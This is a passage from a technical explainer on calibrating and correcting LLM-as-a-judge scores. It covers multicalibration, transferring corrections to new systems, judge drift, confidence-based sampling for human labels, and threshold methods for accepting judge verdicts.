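In the example, long answers scored 0.8 are 30% of the sample and have an average residual of −0.10, so the left side is 0.03. The square root for long answers is 0.31, so the scores satisfy the condition only if α is at least about 0.1.

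The classical way to reach multicalibration is to correct one error at a time:

1. Start with the judge's scores and a list of groups.
2. Calculate the average residual for each group and band on the labelled sample.
3. Find the largest violation and add its average residual to the scores concerned.
4. Recalculate everything, since an answer can belong to several groups, and repeat until no violation exceeds the limit.

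Each step lowers the Brier score on the labelled sample by the share of items moved times the square of the distance moved. The Brier score can't fall below zero, so the process has to stop. In the example, four steps reduce the score from 0.205 to 0.190.

The condition allows large errors in rare groups. If a group contains 1% of the items and has scores of 0.7 but a pass rate of 0.4, its scores are 30 percentage points too high, but the left side is only 0.003. The square root is 0.046, so an α of 0.1 sets the limit at 0.0046, and the group meets the condition.

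### Finding groups without naming them

A developer may not know which groups to list. The CaLLM method searches for them using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts. The researchers subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's and reduced the difference to between 4 and 32 numbers. They gave these to MCGrad, along with the judge's verbalized probability that the first answer was better. MCGrad uses decision trees to find regions where the probability is too high or too low, and corrects it there.

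The study proves a bound on the bias that remains in a group nobody has listed. Roughly, the bias is small if the embeddings capture either the judge's errors or membership of the group. On one data set, the embeddings predicted the order of the answers no better than chance, but CaLLM still removed most of the position bias.

The main judge was Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open model from Meta. The labels were human preferences on four data sets and manually checked correctness on RewardBench. To measure error in a group, the researchers sorted the comparisons by confidence, kept a running total of the residuals, and took the range of that total. The table gives the worst group's error for each bias, before and after correction. These percentages are scaled by prevalence, so they are useful for comparing methods but aren't gaps in percentage points.

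| Data set | Comparisons | Position | Verbosity | Model family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU | 73,900 | 12.3 → 2.8 | 22.5 → 5.6 | not measured |
| Arena | 53,800 | 16.1 → 3.7 | 16.2 → 4.5 | 16.1 → 2.6 |
| PPE | 10,200 | 15.0 → 5.4 | 16.1 → 7.5 | 15.0 → 4.8 |
| RewardBench | 3,000 | 7.4 → 6.9 | 13.1 → 5.2 | 6.8 → 5.2 |
| MT-Bench | 709 | 15.9 → 13.4 | 16.2 → 13.5 | 12.0 → 11.9 |

CaLLM reduced position bias by a median of about 64%, verbosity bias by 60% and family bias by 46%. Four methods designed to remove particular biases, including averaging over both answer orders, reduced them by at most 36%, 22% and 31%, respectively. CaLLM has an advantage in this comparison because, unlike those methods, it fits a correction to human labels.

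Temperature and Platt scaling are fairer comparisons for CaLLM because they learn from the same labels. CaLLM had lower group error than both in all 14 combinations of data set and bias. But Platt scaling achieved most of CaLLM's improvement in log loss on four of the five data sets. On PPE, for example, log loss fell from 0.74 to 0.63 with Platt scaling and to 0.61 with CaLLM.

CaLLM also raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points on average over the raw judge. Some of this gain may come from something other than removing bias, since a program with embeddings and tens of thousands of labels can learn directly which answers people like. The study doesn't compare CaLLM with an ordinary preference model trained on the same embeddings, which would show how much the judge and the multicalibration each contributed.

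The results on the small data sets are more relevant to someone with few labels. Fitting used four fifths of each data set, or about 59,000 labels on PKU but fewer than 600 on MT-Bench, where the reductions were only 1% to 17%. Averaging over both answer orders reduced position bias on RewardBench and family bias on MT-Bench more than CaLLM did. The MT-Bench results are also too noisy to show much, since even the raw judge showed no statistically clear bias there by the study's threshold.

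### The value of naming a bias

Giving MCGrad the order, relative length and model family of the answers reduced the errors further. Verbosity error fell from 5.6 to 2.8 on PKU, from 7.5 to 4.0 on PPE, and by about 32% on average across the five data sets. On RewardBench, position error fell from 6.9 to 4.7, a lower error than averaging over both orders produced.

These attributes cost almost nothing to record. With a few hundred labels, a developer could add just one of them to Platt scaling:

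corrected confidence = σ(a · logit(p) + b + c · length difference)

This correction adds one parameter for each named bias. It can't find unknown biases, but it needs far fewer labels than searching through embeddings. If p is the probability that the first answer is better, the length difference should be the first answer's length minus the second's.

Neither approach shows that length causes the judge's errors. Long answers might be common on topics where the judge is less accurate. Either way, the correction works until the relation between length and topic changes.

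### Moving a correction to a new system

A new chatbot is in effect a new group, and often one with no labels. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (CJE), tested whether a correction fitted on one system's answers also works for others. They used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena and five systems:

- Llama 3.3 70B, the base system
- the same model with a different random seed
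- the same model with a different system prompt
- the larger Llama 3.1 405B
- a system that deliberately gave poor, confusing answers

GPT-4.1-nano was the judge, and GPT-5's ratings, rescaled from 0–100 to 0–1, were used in place of human labels. The results therefore show how well the method recovers GPT-5's average ratings rather than people's.

The correction first uses a smooth function to combine the judge's score with the length of the answer, then uses isotonic regression to convert the rank of the result into an expected label. A simpler version applies isotonic regression to the score alone. Both versions add a residual correction much like AIPW's.

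The 95% intervals based on the judge's raw averages never contained the average GPT-5 rating. In a corrected rerun, coverage was 93.9% without length and 95.6% with it, over 25 combinations of sample size and share of answers labelled. The intervals had to include the uncertainty in the fitted curve, since treating the curve as exact in the original experiments gave coverage of only 15% to 52%. Those experiments excluded the deliberately unhelpful system from the coverage figures, so 95% describes systems to which the correction transferred well.

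Calibration improved the estimated averages much more than the ranking. It reduced the typical error from 0.083 to 0.023, but the raw judge already ordered 90.9% of system pairs correctly. Adding answer length to the calibration raised this to 94.4%, though the typical error was slightly higher than without length, at 0.026. In the best-known result, 99% of pairs were ordered correctly using about 250 labels, which covered 5% of the base system's answers. However, four of the ten pairs include the unhelpful system, which makes them easy to order.

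Landesberg and Narayan also checked two judges against physicians' grades on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations. GPT-4o-mini was overconfident by 24.5 percentage points and Claude Haiku 4.5 by 13.0. With 5% of the labels, the corrected averages came within about 2 points of the full result, although this was a single replay of existing data. An earlier release page for *Causal Judge Evaluation* reports that the two judges differed by up to 73 points on some categories of criteria. Accurate overall averages don't show that the correction worked within those categories.

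### The mean-residual test

To check whether a correction transfers to a new system, a developer can label a random sample of that system's answers and calculate the average residual, which estimates the bias in the corrected average. CJE tests whether the average residual differs from zero, using a stricter threshold when checking several systems.

Three of the four new systems passed. The unhelpful system failed with an average residual of −0.31, so its corrected average was 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. This probably happened because the base system's answers rarely got low scores. With no labels in that range, isotonic regression repeats its lowest fitted value. Before labelling any of the new system's answers, a developer can check whether their scores fall outside the range of the labelled ones.

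The correction also failed, though by less, when GPT-4o-mini judged its own answers to programming problems and unit tests determined which answers were correct. The average residual was −0.065, so the corrected scores were too high on average for the model's own code.

The test can miss errors that cancel. In the opening example, a system that writes equal numbers of long and short answers would pass, even though its long answers score 12 points too high and its short ones 12 points too low. Checking residuals separately by length or score band would reveal these errors.

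The test can also miss a shift because the sample is too small. With yes/no labels, residuals typically have a standard deviation of about 0.45, so a test has an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.18 with 50 labels, or 0.09 with 200. Detecting the verbose system's shift of 0.096 with the same probability would take about 170 labels, so passing the test on a smaller sample doesn't make it safe to treat the shift as zero.

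For this reason, Landesberg and Narayan now warn users that an interval based on another system's labels doesn't account for the risk that the correction won't transfer. Their software marks such results as unchecked until an audit has tested them. When comparing only a few systems, they advise labelling a random sample from each, with at least 20 labels per system. A developer can use those labels to correct each system's average directly, without relying on passing a test.

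### Are judges better at comparing than at scoring?

Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, argues that judges are more useful for comparing answers than for placing them on a scale. He reanalysed a public sample from the CJE study with 480 labelled answers from the base system. The judge gave exactly 0.85 to 61% of them, and its scores correlated only 0.39 with GPT-5's. But in pairs of answers that the judge scored differently, the answer it scored higher also had the higher GPT-5 rating 73.6% of the time.

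He proposes estimating how often one system beats another, rather than each system's average score. The method converts the gap between two scores into a probability of winning, much as Kargi and Salinas did, and then averages these probabilities. A win rate of 65% is easy to interpret and doesn't depend on a score of 0.85 having a fixed meaning.

The evidence that comparisons are more reliable is weak. The 73.6% figure excludes ties, and counting each tie as half correct lowers it to 64.1%. Two normally distributed scores with a correlation of 0.39 would agree on the order of about 63% of pairs. The comparison results therefore contain roughly the same information as the correlation, in a form that looks better.

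Sood also compared 49 pairs of answers to the same prompts. The judge tied 23 of them (46.9%) and was right on 22 of the other 26 (84.6%). It was right on all 18 pairs that involved the deliberately unhelpful system, but on only four of the remaining eight, which is no better than guessing. Sood acknowledges that the sample is small and that his larger set of pairs reuses the same answers many times.

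Comparing answers directly still requires a correction that transfers, because a judge that favours long answers will also favour the more verbose system. Win rates also can't show whether a system is good enough to release, since both systems may be bad. Landesberg and Narayan still estimate averages, but they compare systems using the paired difference on shared prompts. This keeps one advantage of direct comparison, because differences in prompt difficulty largely cancel.

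### When the share of good answers changes

A correction can also fail because good answers have become more or less common. Suppose people passed 75% of the answers in the labelled sample but would pass only 50% of the new ones. If the judge still scores good answers as it did before, and bad ones too, the odds change by a constant factor:

new odds = old odds · [new pass rate / (1 − new pass rate)] / [old pass rate / (1 − old pass rate)]

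An answer with a corrected score of 0.80 has odds of 4 to 1 of passing. The overall pass rate has fallen from 0.75 to 0.50, which divides the odds by 3, so the answer's odds become 4/3, a probability of 0.57. In Platt scaling, only the intercept b needs to change, by −ln 3.

A further CJE experiment measured the error in estimated win rates when the labelled sample's win rate differed from the true rate of about 51%. With samples chosen to have win rates of 30% and 70%, the calibrated estimates were 14 percentage points too low and 14 points too high, respectively. The Rogan-Gladen correction had almost no bias, as Lee and colleagues predicted. When the samples matched the true rate, its typical error was 3.2 points, compared with 0.9 points for calibration.

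The formula fails if the new answers are bad in ways the judge doesn't detect, and unlabelled scores can't rule this out. Two sets of answers could get identical scores from a judge even though people would pass 25% of one and 75% of the other. The formula would then give both sets the same corrected score, which would be at least 25 percentage points off for one of them. Afrin and Shihab prove that the same minimum error applies to any method that has no labels from the new task and makes no assumptions about it.

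They also tested 1,176 transfers of corrections between eight tasks, using 13 judges and scoring them by answer keys or automatic rules. Platt scaling fitted on the old task had a harm rate of 0.34, compared with 0.09 for temperature scaling fitted on 16 labels from the new task.

Sixteen labels are enough to avoid most harm, but too few for accurate probabilities. With 16 labels and an agreement rate of 75%, the earlier formula gives a typical sampling error of about 11 percentage points. Most of the judges were small models whose raw scores were so overconfident that almost any move towards 0.5 would have helped. A better judge would need more labels to show an improvement.

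Measuring how much a judge's accuracy changes between tasks is a poor substitute for refitting the correction. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60% and the average corrected score falls from 0.80 to 0.75, the calibration error on the new task must be at least 0.15. If the average score instead falls to 0.60, the individual scores may be well or badly calibrated. In Afrin and Shihab's main experiment, the correlation between the accuracy gap and the failure of the correction was only 0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero. Measuring the gap also requires labels from the new task, and those labels are better used to fit a new correction.

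### When the judge or its workload changes

Updating a judge can also make its correction useless. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reran a scoring pipeline with Mistral-Small 3.2 in place of 3.1 and changed nothing else. The new judge gave a single score to 93% of the proposals, and 59% of the proposals in the selected top 30% changed.

The paper distinguishes three effects of an update. All the scores may move up or down, the judge may weigh its criteria differently, or it may use fewer distinct scores. Recalibration can fix a general shift, but it can't restore an ordering that has got worse or separate proposals that now share a score. Those problems may require a different prompt or judge.

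A judge's agreement with people can also fall even when the judge stays the same. *PromptOps* (2026) calls this judge drift and attributes it to changes in users' behaviour, the application's policies or the cases the judge receives. In tests with two judge models, repeatedly optimizing the prompt could recover the lost performance. The developer must then refit the calibration curve.

*Who Drifted* (2026) proposes using an anchor set of answers with fixed human labels to tell a changed judge from a changed workload. The developer periodically has the judge rescore these answers. Neither the answers nor their labels change, so a lasting change in the scores must come from the judge, although a judge that runs at a temperature above zero will also vary a little by chance. If the anchor scores are stable but residuals on newly labelled answers have moved, the cause is the workload or the people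 labelling it.

When a new version of the judge comes out, the developer can reuse the existing labels if the labelled answers still resemble the current ones. The developer scores those answers with the new judge and refits the curve to their labels. It is best to do this before switching, while both versions are available to compare.

A changing workload needs new labels. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a system in which people label about 300 explanations a week. The sample includes explanations that the judge approved, rejected or sent back for revision, and it overrepresents newer catalogue items, where drift is most likely. Detecting drift triggers retuning, and someone reviews the new instructions before they go live. Such a sample is good for finding problems, but it needs reweighting before it can be used to correct an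 average.

It makes sense to refit the correction after any change to the judge model, its prompt or the labelling guidelines, and before comparing a new system that writes noticeably different answers. Between refits, a small random sample of human-labelled answers can show whether the average residual has shifted enough to matter. The developer should decide in advance how large a shift matters, based on the decision the scores will inform. For example, a shift of 0.03 could change which of two systems scores higher if they are 0.02 apart, but not if they are 0.20 apart.

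### What fresh labels can repair

Human labels on a random sample of each system's answers remove the bias in that system's average, whether the cause is a new writing style, a different pass rate or scores outside the old range. With 100 labels each for the verbose and terse systems, and many more answers scored by the judge, the corrected difference would have a standard error of about 0.06. The terse system's true lead of 0.14 would then probably be distinguishable from noise.

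Correcting individual confidences takes more labels, because the correction has to be right at each score and in each group that matters. If only 5% of the answers are in one language, a random sample of 200 will contain about ten of them. The developer can label more answers in that language, but must then weight each language by its share of all answers when computing the overall average.

New labels can't recover distinctions the judge no longer makes, or remove a bias it shares with the annotators, such as a preference for long answers.

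## Using confidence to choose which items people label

The corrections so far assume that people label a random sample. A developer can instead use the judge's confidence to choose which items people label. A developer who wants to estimate an average can send people more of the low-confidence items, though this usually saves few labels. One who needs a verdict on every item can accept the judge's high-confidence verdicts and have people label the rest, which often removes about half of the human work.

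### Sampling uncertain items more often

Suppose each item has its own probability π of going to a person, which the developer fixes before seeing its label. With T items in all, AIPW then divides each labelled residual by that item's probability:

(1/T) · [Σ q over all items + Σ (Y − q)/π over labelled items]

An item with π = 0.05 gets a label one time in 20, but its residual then counts 20 times, so on average it contributes exactly its residual. The estimate therefore stays unbiased however bad the scores are, as long as every item has some chance of getting a label. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, give its variance as

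(1/T) · [Var(Y) + average of (Y − q)² · (1/π − 1)]

To find the best probabilities, let v be the average squared residual in a group of similar items. One extra label in that group lowers the variance in proportion to v/π². If this ratio is higher in one group than in another, moving a label to the first group helps. The best allocation makes the ratio equal everywhere, so π must be proportional to √v. When q is calibrated, Y is 1 with probability q, and v is q(1 − q). The rule is then

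π proportional to √(q(1 − q))

The square root keeps the differences in labeling probability moderate. It is 0.50 for a score of 0.5, 0.30 for 0.9 and 0.10 for 0.99, so an item scored 0.5 is only five times as likely to be labeled as one scored 0.99.

In the earlier example with three scores, 2,000 answers and 200 labels, the expected number of labels at each score depends on the sampling rule as follows. All three rules use calibrated scores in the average, so they differ only in which answers people label.

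| Judge's raw score | Share that people pass | Random sample | Rule with calibrated scores | Rule with raw scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 25% | 60 | 65 | 54 |
| 0.80 | 55% | 60 | 75 | 99 |
| 0.98 | 90% | 80 | 60 | 46 |
| Variance against random sampling | | | 4.1% lower | 1.5% higher |

With calibrated scores, the gain is equivalent to labeling about nine more items at random. It is small because √(q(1 − q)) only ranges from 0.30 to 0.50 across the three groups. If half the items had a pass rate of 99% and the other half 50%, the same rule would cut the part of the variance that comes from the residuals by 31%.

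The raw scores do harm because the judge is overconfident at both ends of its scale. A score of 0.98 implies that people fail 2% of the answers with that score, but they fail 10%. The rule therefore assigns too few labels to that group, and each failure people find there counts as about 17.

More extreme overconfidence can make the estimate less precise than it would be without a judge. If the top score were 0.999 instead of 0.98 and the pass rate stayed the same, the variance would be 85% higher than with random sampling. The 200 labels would then give about the same precision as 150 random labels used without a judge.

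Zrnic and Candès reduce this risk by averaging the rule's probabilities with those of random sampling. In the example with a top score of 0.999, an equal mix gives a 1% decrease instead of the 85% increase. With the original raw scores, the same mix gives a 3.4% decrease, most of what calibration achieves. In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) choose the mix from data by estimating the judge's errors and allowing for mistakes in that estimate. On a survey about approval of a presidential candidate, with a poorly trained prediction model, sampling by uncertainty did worse than random sampling, and their mixed rule did better than both. They prove that the mix does at least as well as random sampling, but the proof applies to large samples and assumes a good estimate of the best mix.

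### How many labels this has saved

Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, tested confidence-based sampling with GPT-4o, which classified texts and then stated the probability that its answer was right. As human labels came in, they trained a model to predict GPT-4o's squared error from its stated confidence, without assuming that this confidence was calibrated. They then sampled texts for human labeling in proportion to the square root of the predicted error. They also chose the weight λ on GPT-4o's answers, as PPI++ does.

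The table shows how much 500 human labels gained in value, compared with using a random sample of labels alone. The last column is for random sampling with λ fixed at 1.

| Quantity estimated | Confidence-based sampling | Random sampling, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of hedging on perceived politeness | +30% | −17% |
| Effect of "we" and "us" on perceived politeness | +319% | −8% |
| Link between affirming words and stance on global warming | +103% | +14% |
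| Share of left-leaning articles | +30% | +21% |
| Share of right-leaning articles | +64% | +61% |

The confidence-based intervals contained the full-data value in 91% to 97% of runs, against a target of 90%. For all five quantities, the method needed at least 25% fewer human labels than using only human labels on randomly chosen items. Treating GPT-4o's answers as human labels gave intervals that missed the stance value in every run.

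The last two rows are the closest to estimating a chatbot's pass rate, and choosing which items to label added little in them. A gain of 30% instead of 21% makes each label worth about 8% more, and 64% instead of 61% makes it worth about 2% more. Even these differences may overstate the benefit of the sampling, because the comparison method couldn't adjust λ. Another likely cause of the large gain for "we" and "us" is that the sampling rule for the two politeness effects also favoured texts with more influence on the estimate.

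A separate test on the stance task started from a smaller gain of 43%, and adding noise to the confidences lowered it only to 41%. Gligorić and colleagues attribute this robustness to λ. The small drop also suggests that much of the gain didn't depend on precise confidence.

A developer also has to decide how many items to judge and how many to label. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the best share of items to label at random when a judge call costs c times as much as a human label:

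share = √(c · MSE / (Var(Y) − MSE))

With the calibrated scores in the example, the judge's mean squared error (MSE) is 0.1665 and Var(Y) is 0.24. If a judge call costs a hundredth as much as a human label, people should label 15% of the answers, and the total cost for a given precision is 21% lower than with human labels alone. If a judge call costs a thousandth as much, people should label about 5%.

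Angelopoulos and colleagues also derive a rule that varies the probability by item. It follows the square-root rule up to a limit and sends every item above that limit to a person. In their simulations, it beat a constant probability by a useful margin only when the judge's errors were much larger on some items than on others. They also point to a cold-start problem, which is that nobody knows where the judge makes mistakes until people have labelled some items.

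The same principle can be used to divide labels between questions or between chatbots. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) allocates human answers to survey questions in proportion to √A, where A is the variance that remains after PPI++ has made the best use of the model's predictions. If A is 0.16 for one question and 0.04 for another, the first should get twice as many answers. Splitting 300 answers 200 to 100 gives an average variance 10% lower than splitting them equally.

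The method predicts A for new questions from the wording of the questions and answer options, using data from earlier questions. In two surveys, with predictions from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, it reduced the mean squared error by 11.4% and 10.5% compared with collecting equal numbers of human answers per question and using no model. This is equivalent to needing about 11% and 10% fewer human answers. PPI++ alone accounted for 3.6 and 1.5 percentage points of the reduction, and the allocation accounted for the rest. Some of the allocation's benefit may come from people's answers varying more on some questions than on others, which would justify unequal numbers even without a language model.

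Random sampling is usually the better choice for estimating a single average. The likely gain from confidence-based sampling is a few per cent, and a random sample is easier to reuse for fitting a correction or setting a threshold. When a developer is evaluating many chatbots or tasks, it makes more sense to vary how many labels each one gets.

### Accepting verdicts above a threshold

Suppose a threshold accepts 56% of the judge's verdicts, and people agree with 90% of those. If people decide the other 44%, about 94% of the final decisions match the human label.

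Choosing the lowest threshold that reached 90% agreement on the labelled sample is unsafe, because some thresholds reach it by luck. When Jung and colleagues did this for GPT-4-turbo's verdicts on summaries, the accepted verdicts reached 90% agreement on new data in only 47.5% of runs. Their own method works as follows:

1. People label a random sample of items.
2. The developer starts with a high threshold and counts the accepted verdicts and the disagreements among them.
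3. From these counts, the developer calculates an upper bound on the true disagreement rate that is too low at most 10% of the time.
4. If the bound is no higher than 10%, the developer lowers the threshold a little and repeats the test. At the first failure, the developer stops and uses the last threshold that passed.

The test for choosing a confidence threshold ensures, with a probability of at least 90%, that people agree with at least 90% of the accepted verdicts. It uses a binomial bound, which is strict in small samples. A threshold passes with at most one disagreement in 50 accepted verdicts, or at most 14 in 200. With fewer than 22 accepted verdicts, it can't pass even if people agree with all of them, so the first threshold tested has to be low enough to accept at least 22.

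*SCOPE* uses a more lenient rule. For a maximum disagreement rate α, a threshold is acceptable if

(disagreements + 1) / (accepted verdicts) ≤ α

The added 1 allows for the possibility that the next verdict is wrong. With α = 0.10, the rule allows four disagreements among 50 accepted verdicts and 19 among 200. It accepts more because it guarantees only that the disagreement rate is at most 10% on average over possible labelled samples. Any one sample may give a threshold with a disagreement rate above 10%, and when the average is just below the limit, many samples probably will.

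### Why the order matters more than the numbers

Both methods use labels to set the threshold, so neither assumes that a confidence of 0.9 means 90% agreement. They depend on discrimination, which is how well the confidences rank right verdicts above wrong ones, and rescaling the confidences doesn't change that. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time and the target is 90%. If every right verdict ranked above every wrong one, the developer could accept 89% of the verdicts and still meet the target. If the order were random, the accepted verdicts would be right 80% of the time on average, whatever the threshold.

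*SCOPE* shows that a judge's confidence can be well calibrated but useless for ranking its verdicts by how likely they are to be correct. When Llama-3.1-70B judged pairs from MT-Bench, its verbalized confidence had an ECE of 0.096, about half that of its token probability (0.185). But the AUROC was only 0.484 for verbalized confidence, compared with 0.741 for token probability. Across four judges and three data sets, the AUROC of verbalized confidence was never above 0.502, so using a threshold on it to select verdicts would have been almost no better than selecting them at random.

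Ranking verdicts better by confidence can also more than make up for a stricter rule. With Qwen2.5-7B on MT-Bench, a threshold on token probability, without the added 1, accepted 10.2% of the verdicts at a target of 90% agreement. *SCOPE* accepted 24.6% despite the added 1, because it averaged the probabilities over both answer orders.

Jung and colleagues improved the ordering with "simulated annotators". They ran the judge five times, each time with a different set of five examples of human preferences in the prompt, and averaged the probabilities. On one set of chatbot answers, this raised GPT-4-turbo's AUROC from 0.64 to 0.72. They also started with a cheap judge and passed uncertain items to stronger ones, giving no verdict if the last judge was still uncertain.

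With 500 labels and a target of 90% agreement, this cascade accepted 55.7% of the summary items and met the target in 90.8% of runs. On Chatbot Arena, with a target of 85%, it accepted 63.2% and met the target in 91.0% of runs. One simulated annotator did nearly as well as five, accepting 60.9% at less than a quarter of the cost. The items the cascade rejected were also harder for people, whose agreement with each other averaged 82% on those items and 90% on the accepted ones.

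*SCOPE* used 1,000 labels and a target of 90% agreement. Depending on the judge, it accepted 25% to 54% of the verdicts on MT-Bench, 43% to 58% on Chatbot Arena and 59% to 98% on RewardBench, where the judges were more accurate. Average disagreement was between 9.7% and 9.9%. The study left out pairs that people had labeled ties, so a developer whose data include ties would probably have to send more items to people.

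*Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (Jin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) trains a small neural network to order the verdicts. Its inputs are the judge's probabilities under many different sets of example preferences. Training penalizes the network whenever a right verdict doesn't score higher than a wrong one by a certain margin, and also adjusts that margin. For Mistral-7B, the network's AUROC was 0.67 on AlpacaEval and 0.71 on Chatbot Arena, compared with 0.58 and 0.68 for simulated annotators.

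The table shows the results for two cascades at a target of 85% agreement. Both end with GPT-OSS-120B. The first starts with Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-72B, and the second with Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B.

| Data set | Accepted, first cascade | Runs that met the target | Accepted, second cascade | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 38.4% | 94.8% | 54.5% | 82.1% |
| HH-RLHF | 36.9% | 51.6% | 47.2% | 42.8% |
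| Chatbot Arena | 56.4% | 92.7% | 85.2% | 77.9% |
| TL;DR summaries | 47.6% | 79.2% | 58.9% | 64.3% |

The learned order met the target more often than simulated annotators in all eight cases, by 2 to 9 percentage points, but it reached the promised 90% in only two. Jin and colleagues attribute such failures to confidence that doesn't rise steadily with agreement. This can't be the whole explanation, because the step-by-step test doesn't need a perfect order to be valid. It can choose a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes, which happens at most 10% of the time. A poor order mainly makes the test stop early and accept fewer verdicts. Some of the shortfall may come from noise in the test sets, since a run counts as a failure if its measured agreement is just below 85%. Setting separate thresholds for three judges may account for more of it.

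The learned order also needs about 3,000 training examples, on top of the 500 labels used to set the thresholds. With five annotators and five examples each, the method as the paper defines it runs the judge 155 times for every comparison.

All these guarantees apply to new items that are like the labelled ones, and to the accepted verdicts as a whole rather than to each group of answers. Jung and colleagues tested one kind of difference between labelled and new items. They set thresholds on some chatbots' answers, applied them to other chatbots' answers, and still met the target in more than 90% of runs.

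### Refitting the curve on selected labels

Once a threshold is in use, people label only the items whose confidence falls below it. Refitting the calibration curve on these labels requires no extra labeling, but they don't represent the items that only the judge labels.

Suppose the developer in the three-score example accepts the judge's verdicts on answers scored 0.05 and 0.98, and has people label only those scored 0.80. People pass 55% of the answers they label. Temperature scaling fitted to these labels correctly changes 0.80 to 0.55, but it also changes 0.98 to 0.64, although people would pass 90% of those answers. Adding the labelled answers' average residual, −0.25, to every score would be worse. It would lower the estimated pass rate from 0.65 to 0.40, when the true rate is 0.60.

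If the score alone determines which items people label, the labels give the right pass rate at each score that has labels. When people label only items below a threshold, a flexible calibration curve can therefore be correct below that threshold, but it has no data above it. If something else also affects the selection, such as a user complaint, the labels can give the wrong pass rate even at scores that have labels.

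The solution is to also send people a random share of the accepted items, and to weight each label by 1/π when refitting, where π is the item's probability of being sent for labelling. In Platt scaling, the weight multiplies each label's contribution to the log loss. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) uses the same weights for statistics calculated over pairs of items, which would otherwise also be biased when the sampling rule favours some items.

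In the example, the developer could label 5% of the 1,400 accepted answers. These 70 labels would each have a weight of 20, and the 600 labels below the threshold would each have a weight of 1. If the developer estimated an overall average without the judge's scores, the 670 labels would give only about as much precision as 140 random ones, because only 70 of them represent the accepted answers. Weighting can't help if the developer labels none of the accepted answers, because their probability of selection is then zero. The 70 labels are also the only direct check on whether people still agree with the verdicts the judge makes alone.
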